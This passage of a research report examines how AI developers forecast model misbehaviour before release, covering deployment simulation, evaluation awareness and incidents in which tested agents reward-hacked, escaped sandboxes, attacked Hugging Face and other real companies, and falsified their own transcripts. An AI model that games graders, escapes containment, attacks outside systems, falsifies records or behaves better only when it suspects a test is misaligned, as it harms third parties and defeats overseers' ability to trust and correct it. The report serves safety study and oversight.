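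Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right about 84% of the changes that were at least 1.5-fold. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses in the first row were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted nothing. The simulation's one miss in that row was the rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2, which the Challenging Prompts also got wrong.

Large changes matter most to developers, but nobody knows before release which changes will be large, so when they see a forecast of a rise, they can't tell which row of the table applies.

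The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives a median error of 1.5 times, with the worst errors about ten times larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
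| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate speech | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation succeeded in the first row, where the rate of lying about tools more than tripled and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. Its worst failure is in the last row, *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, falling to 17 cases per million replies, but it tripled to 352, about 21 times the forecast.

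Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a very simple forecast, in which every rate stays the same as for the previous model. The score for each kind of misbehaviour was

−(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of cases in N real replies. A forecast scores badly if it made the observed count improbable, and errors on common misbehaviour count for more. The forecast for made-up facts was wrong by only 2.5 times, but it cost more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking because made-up facts were nine times as common.

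The simulation had the better score on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. If each difference were equally likely to favour either method, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the study gives no evidence for the hypothesis.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than a forecast of no change on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on the rates that changed most, so this comparison favours the simulation. They also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates (on a logarithmic scale) across three releases. But some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, and any forecast that preserves those differences will correlate well. On the published figures for GPT-5.4,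 the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the forecast of no change.

The simulation's rate estimates were more accurate than those from the Challenging Prompts for six of nine kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. They had also revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at its real rates. Another correction, to GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts, counted against their own method, because they had registered the rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was.

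### New kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI describes it as a form of reward hacking. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of that release and found the behaviour. However, this is only one case, and the behaviour is fairly common.

After GPT-5.4's release, the audit found no new kinds of behaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. Williams and colleagues assume that the audit detects any behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they can be 95% confident that no new kind occurs more often than about once in 35,000 replies. The rule of three would give a bound of about 1 in 230,000, but only if the audit detected every case.

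OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so directed searches and forecasts from the riskiest queries are still needed.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different prompts. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product:

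real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate when replaying GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate when replaying GPT-5.4's conversations / forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations)

The first factor measures the effect of the simulated environment, and the second measures the effect of the prompts. The second was never more than about 2.5 in either direction, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the software serving real users. They have since fixed this, but the study includes no later forecast to show how much the fix helped.

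Prompts also change while a model is in use. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions then. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, but that won't help when a new model attracts new uses, such as those that come with a new tool.

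### Simulating tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files, websites and other systems. Letting an untested model use the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model make up the response to each tool call. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

The second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of online services. A judge built on GPT-5.4 was then given one real and one simulated continuation and asked to identify the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked this extra information and 49.5% when the model had it; random guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 also produced the simulated tool responses, so a stronger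 model might detect differences that this judge missed.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this way, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study doesn't compare that prediction with how GPT-5.5 later behaved.

The digital bank Nubank uses a simpler kind of simulation for its customer-service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank substitutes artificial responses for any tool that could change something. The simulation caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration before they reached customers. It can't test the systems behind the tools, and Nubank still bases its release decisions on results with real customers.

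### Can anyone outside the developer check?

Outside researchers don't have recent ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. Predictions from these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified, 63.9% of the time, which of two models would misbehave more.

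The grader used the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, to detect misaligned actions. An outside auditor would usually also lack access to this reasoning. Without it, the average error on those actions rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

No outside group appears to have published a replication of the deployment simulation study by early December 2026. An outside group could use WildChat to make forecasts, but only the developer can check them against what the model does after release. The evidence for the method therefore comes from one company's study of its own models, with its own graders, though the company did publish results that count against the method.

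### How often do models recognise a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a fresh copy of the model whether a whole exchange was a test. They searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also searched for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied metagaming in OpenAI's models in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Metagaming became more common as OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning to make it more capable.

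| Measure | Conventional tests | Real ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy calls the exchange a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The model mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The fresh copy judged 5.1% of the simulated conversations to be tests, and the other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This is good evidence that replayed conversations don't look like tests. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations that an older model began, and it might notice that it didn't write the earlier replies.

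Each measure can also mislead. The fresh copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Asking a model afterwards also doesn't show whether it recognised the test while answering, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. Searching the chain of thought finds only what the model writes down. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor, but could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

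Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can look for signs that it recognises a test, even when its output doesn't mention this. In all six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied, a simple classifier could use the activations to tell test prompts from real ones. Given one of each, it would identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time. The activations therefore contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but this result doesn't show that the models use it.

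### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The usual worry is that a model behaves well in tests only because it detects that it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception, and the share of tests in which it hid or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that the model's greater awareness of being tested might explain part of the fall.

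Telling a language model that it may be monitored can change its behaviour. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues, who told ten models to follow a rule that went against a value such as sympathy. On average, the models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model.

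But a model can also behave worse in a test than in real use. According to Infobae, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI published a study in November 2026 of whether six models respect warnings. They compared the models' behaviour in a test with their behaviour in roughly similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Every model respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

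In 57% to 84% of test runs, the models said they were being tested, and what they thought the test was about seemed to affect how often they succeeded. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, perhaps because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The runs may have differed in other ways, so the wrong guess may not explain the whole gap.

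In the Codex sessions from real use, the models said they were being tested between 4.6% and 23.5% of the time, compared with 0.018% for GPT-5.2 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The models and measurement methods differed, but part of the gap probably comes from the situations. According to a reply on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and unexpected changes to files make models suspect a test, even in real use. These are also situations in which an agent might do something harmful. The rate of suspicion may therefore be much higher in the conversations that matter most for safety than it is on average.

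To find out whether recognition causes the change in behaviour, researchers can add or remove it and leave everything else the same. The results so far conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises several of these experiments:

- Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited the chain of thought to insert or remove reasoning about being tested, and this changed how often models acted deceptively.
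- Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits in open reasoning models and found small effects at most.
- Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) adjusted internal activations instead. Behaviour changed, but by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model.

The clearest success is an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). They trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its activations during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. They knew what the hidden behaviour was because they had trained the model to have it. A developer testing a new model doesn't know what hidden behaviour to look for, and has to hope that the adjustment stops the model from recognising the test without changing anything else.

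### What the latest system cards report

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both models' outputs included stated suspicions of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

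The system card also covers awareness that the model doesn't mention. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activations in each audit transcript, and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the share of transcripts that reached this score:

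| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

In April, Anthropic found signs in about 29% of transcripts that Claude Mythos Preview privately suspected it was being tested, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, another page of the outside summary. That figure isn't comparable with the later ones because it counts transcripts whether or not the suspicion affected a choice.

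cheema objects that the new system card hardly says how awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the 43% of transcripts contain better behaviour than the model would show in real use, the audit is too favourable. If the model guessed wrongly what the auditors wanted, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study, the audit may be too harsh. Anthropic has a way to investigate this. According to Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, it studied the effect of suppressing the internal signs of awareness in Claude Mythos Preview.

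An outside test suggests that the effect on Fable 5.2 could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line describing it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models on a set of such traps, but it still exploited flaws in a programming test that wasn't designed as a trap. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

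*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

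## What has to happen between testing and full release?

A policy that might be dangerous must be tested where it can do no damage. Skalse and colleagues assumed this was possible when they recommended learning a policy in "a safe and controlled setting". But in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

### Isolation against realism

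Developers test agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer whose programs are not supposed to affect anything outside it. A sandbox with no connections would be the safest, but developers couldn't use it to see how an agent behaves when it installs software, searches the web or uses a company's systems. Each connection that makes the test more realistic also gives the agent a possible way out. OpenAI's sandboxes could fetch software packages from an internal service that had some access to the internet. OpenAI says its controls balanced security and usefulness based on the threats it understood at the time.

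Realistic details can also confuse the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) points out that such evaluations often contain convincing targets, so a model can't conclude from a convincing target that it has left the exercise. An obviously artificial sandbox would avoid this confusion, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

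Developers also switch off safeguards in these tests to measure the most a model could do, so the system in the sandbox is more dangerous than the one they would release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a test built after the incident, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

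### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service and used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the records and counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

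The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The attack was a case of reward hacking. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most agents had already obtained the right code by cheating, but they believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check how agents found the code, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced complex cheating, which had become more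 common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After the package service failed in early July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, but OpenAI did not detect the wider activity until 19 July.

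METR also found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsehoods. Developers rely on such transcripts to judge what happened in a test, so a model that can alter them can weaken the evidence for or against its release.

### Anthropic's open connection

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, all in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they didn't have to break out because a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

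In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

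Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mostly written that they were in a simulation. It later revised this view and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on their own statements. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points within the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they restarted the internal research model, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop in the original incident may have been luck.

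The researchers also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The result therefore doesn't show what they would do on a real network, and the researchers can't safely test them on one. When the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

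### What the developers changed

Both companies had depended too much on a single barrier. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in more strongly isolated sandboxes with two separate layers of network control, so that one flaw should not be enough for the code to escape. It also requires automated monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from the monitor is false.

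Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules:

- Cut off internet access by default, and check this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real tests begin.
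- Confirm that every task has a solution, since agents with impossible tasks tend to look for one elsewhere.
- Write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims that the internet is unavailable.

The last rule barely reduces realism. If the sandbox has a fault, an instruction still applies, but a false claim gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

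OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. Anthropic found that its new monitors of written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch this behaviour reliably.

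### Releasing a policy in stages

Even a perfectly isolated test leaves a policy's effects on the real world unknown. A developer can introduce those effects gradually:

| Stage | What happens to the new policy's actions | What it can reveal that simulation can't | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The system logs them but carries out the old policy's actions | Responses to live requests on the real software | Anything that follows from the new policy's own actions |
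| Limited release | They take effect for a small share of users | Real effects, and how people respond | Failures too rare to appear among those users |
| Wider release | They take effect for most or all users, under monitoring | Rarer failures, new uses and attackers who adapt | Failures that the monitors don't recognise |

Shadow running resembles deployment simulation, but it uses live requests and the software that will serve real users. Williams and colleagues suspected that a difference in that software had caused their worst forecast, and shadow running would remove such a difference. But only the old policy's actions are carried out. If the new policy for the sweeping robot proposes leaving a dirty floor alone, the old one sweeps it anyway, so the log never records what the new policy does on a floor that has stayed dirty. An agent that needs the result of one action to choose the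 next can't go many steps in shadow mode unless those results are simulated.

In a limited release, the new policy's actions have real consequences, but for fewer people. If 1% of conversations go to the new version, a chatbot that would fail ten times a day in full use fails only about once every ten days. The developer therefore has to wait longer to learn about rare failures.

During wider release, developers need monitoring to notice failures and a *rollback*, a quick way to return to the old policy. A rollback stops further harm but doesn't undo earlier harm. The harmful software that Mythos 5 published was available for only about an hour, and removing it could not recover the credentials it had stolen.

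Nubank tested customer-service agents in simulation before a limited release. In the simulation, described in *Screen Before You Serve*, a candidate agent talks to artificial customers and receives artificial tool responses. A candidate that meets a criterion fixed in advance can go on to a live comparison with the current agent. The bank screened 29 configurations of open models in over 16,000 simulated conversations. In the live comparison, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person was 8.82 percentage points higher with the selected model than with the current agent, with no statistically significant change in satisfaction.

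The simulation was therefore useful for choosing what to try on real customers. The study also reports a high correlation between simulated and real scores, but it was calculated from only four versions of an agent. A simulated tool that reports a replacement card as ordered can't show whether the bank's systems would send it to the right address, or send two cards if the agent repeated a slow request. The live comparison is the first chance to see such errors, but the bank's two main measures are proxies for good service, and neither is designed to detect rare harm.

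### Do test results change decisions?

Stages protect people only if a bad result can stop a policy from reaching the next stage. For example, Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Test results can also change training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after finding signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of the environments.

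But people can also overrule a warning. OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the alert in June, and some of Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed flagged training environments as false alarms. Companies have more reason to publicise the releases they stop than the warnings they ignore, so we can't tell from the known cases how often tests change a decision.

### Clearance for training

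The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring developers to validate a policy before deployment would not have applied. Agents had also started leaving each other messages during training runs in May, before the evaluation that led to the breach.

Anthropic has experimental evidence that flawed rewards can make training itself dangerous. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

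One response is to require a *safety case* before training as well as before release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to both developing and deploying AI systems, and counts training as development. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases before frontier training continues, so training would need its own clearance. By contrast, the risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models it has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get round oversight.

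A safety case for training has to rely on indirect evidence, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while the company used smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted the large run two days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Smaller runs can reveal faults in the rewards and safeguards, but a more capable model may fail in ways that don't show up in smaller runs. A safety case can also rest on a false premise. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the breach, and a safety case written in June could have cited those tests.

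### Outside evaluators

A developer that writes its own safety case has a commercial interest in accepting it, and may not look for evidence against it. Anthropic started searching for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. In a follow-up letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest of the three incidents went undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

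Outside evaluators have less reason to overlook a problem, but they depend on the developer for access. For METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period they could examine. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, so METR's report is no evidence that the remedies work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

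METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It needed them to analyse around 1,300 very long transcripts, and it had to leave much of that work to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR also acknowledges that it considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

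METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to allowing such an investigation, because it runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information.

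Outside testing also creates a risk, because an unreleased model runs without its usual safeguards in more places. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by an outside partner.
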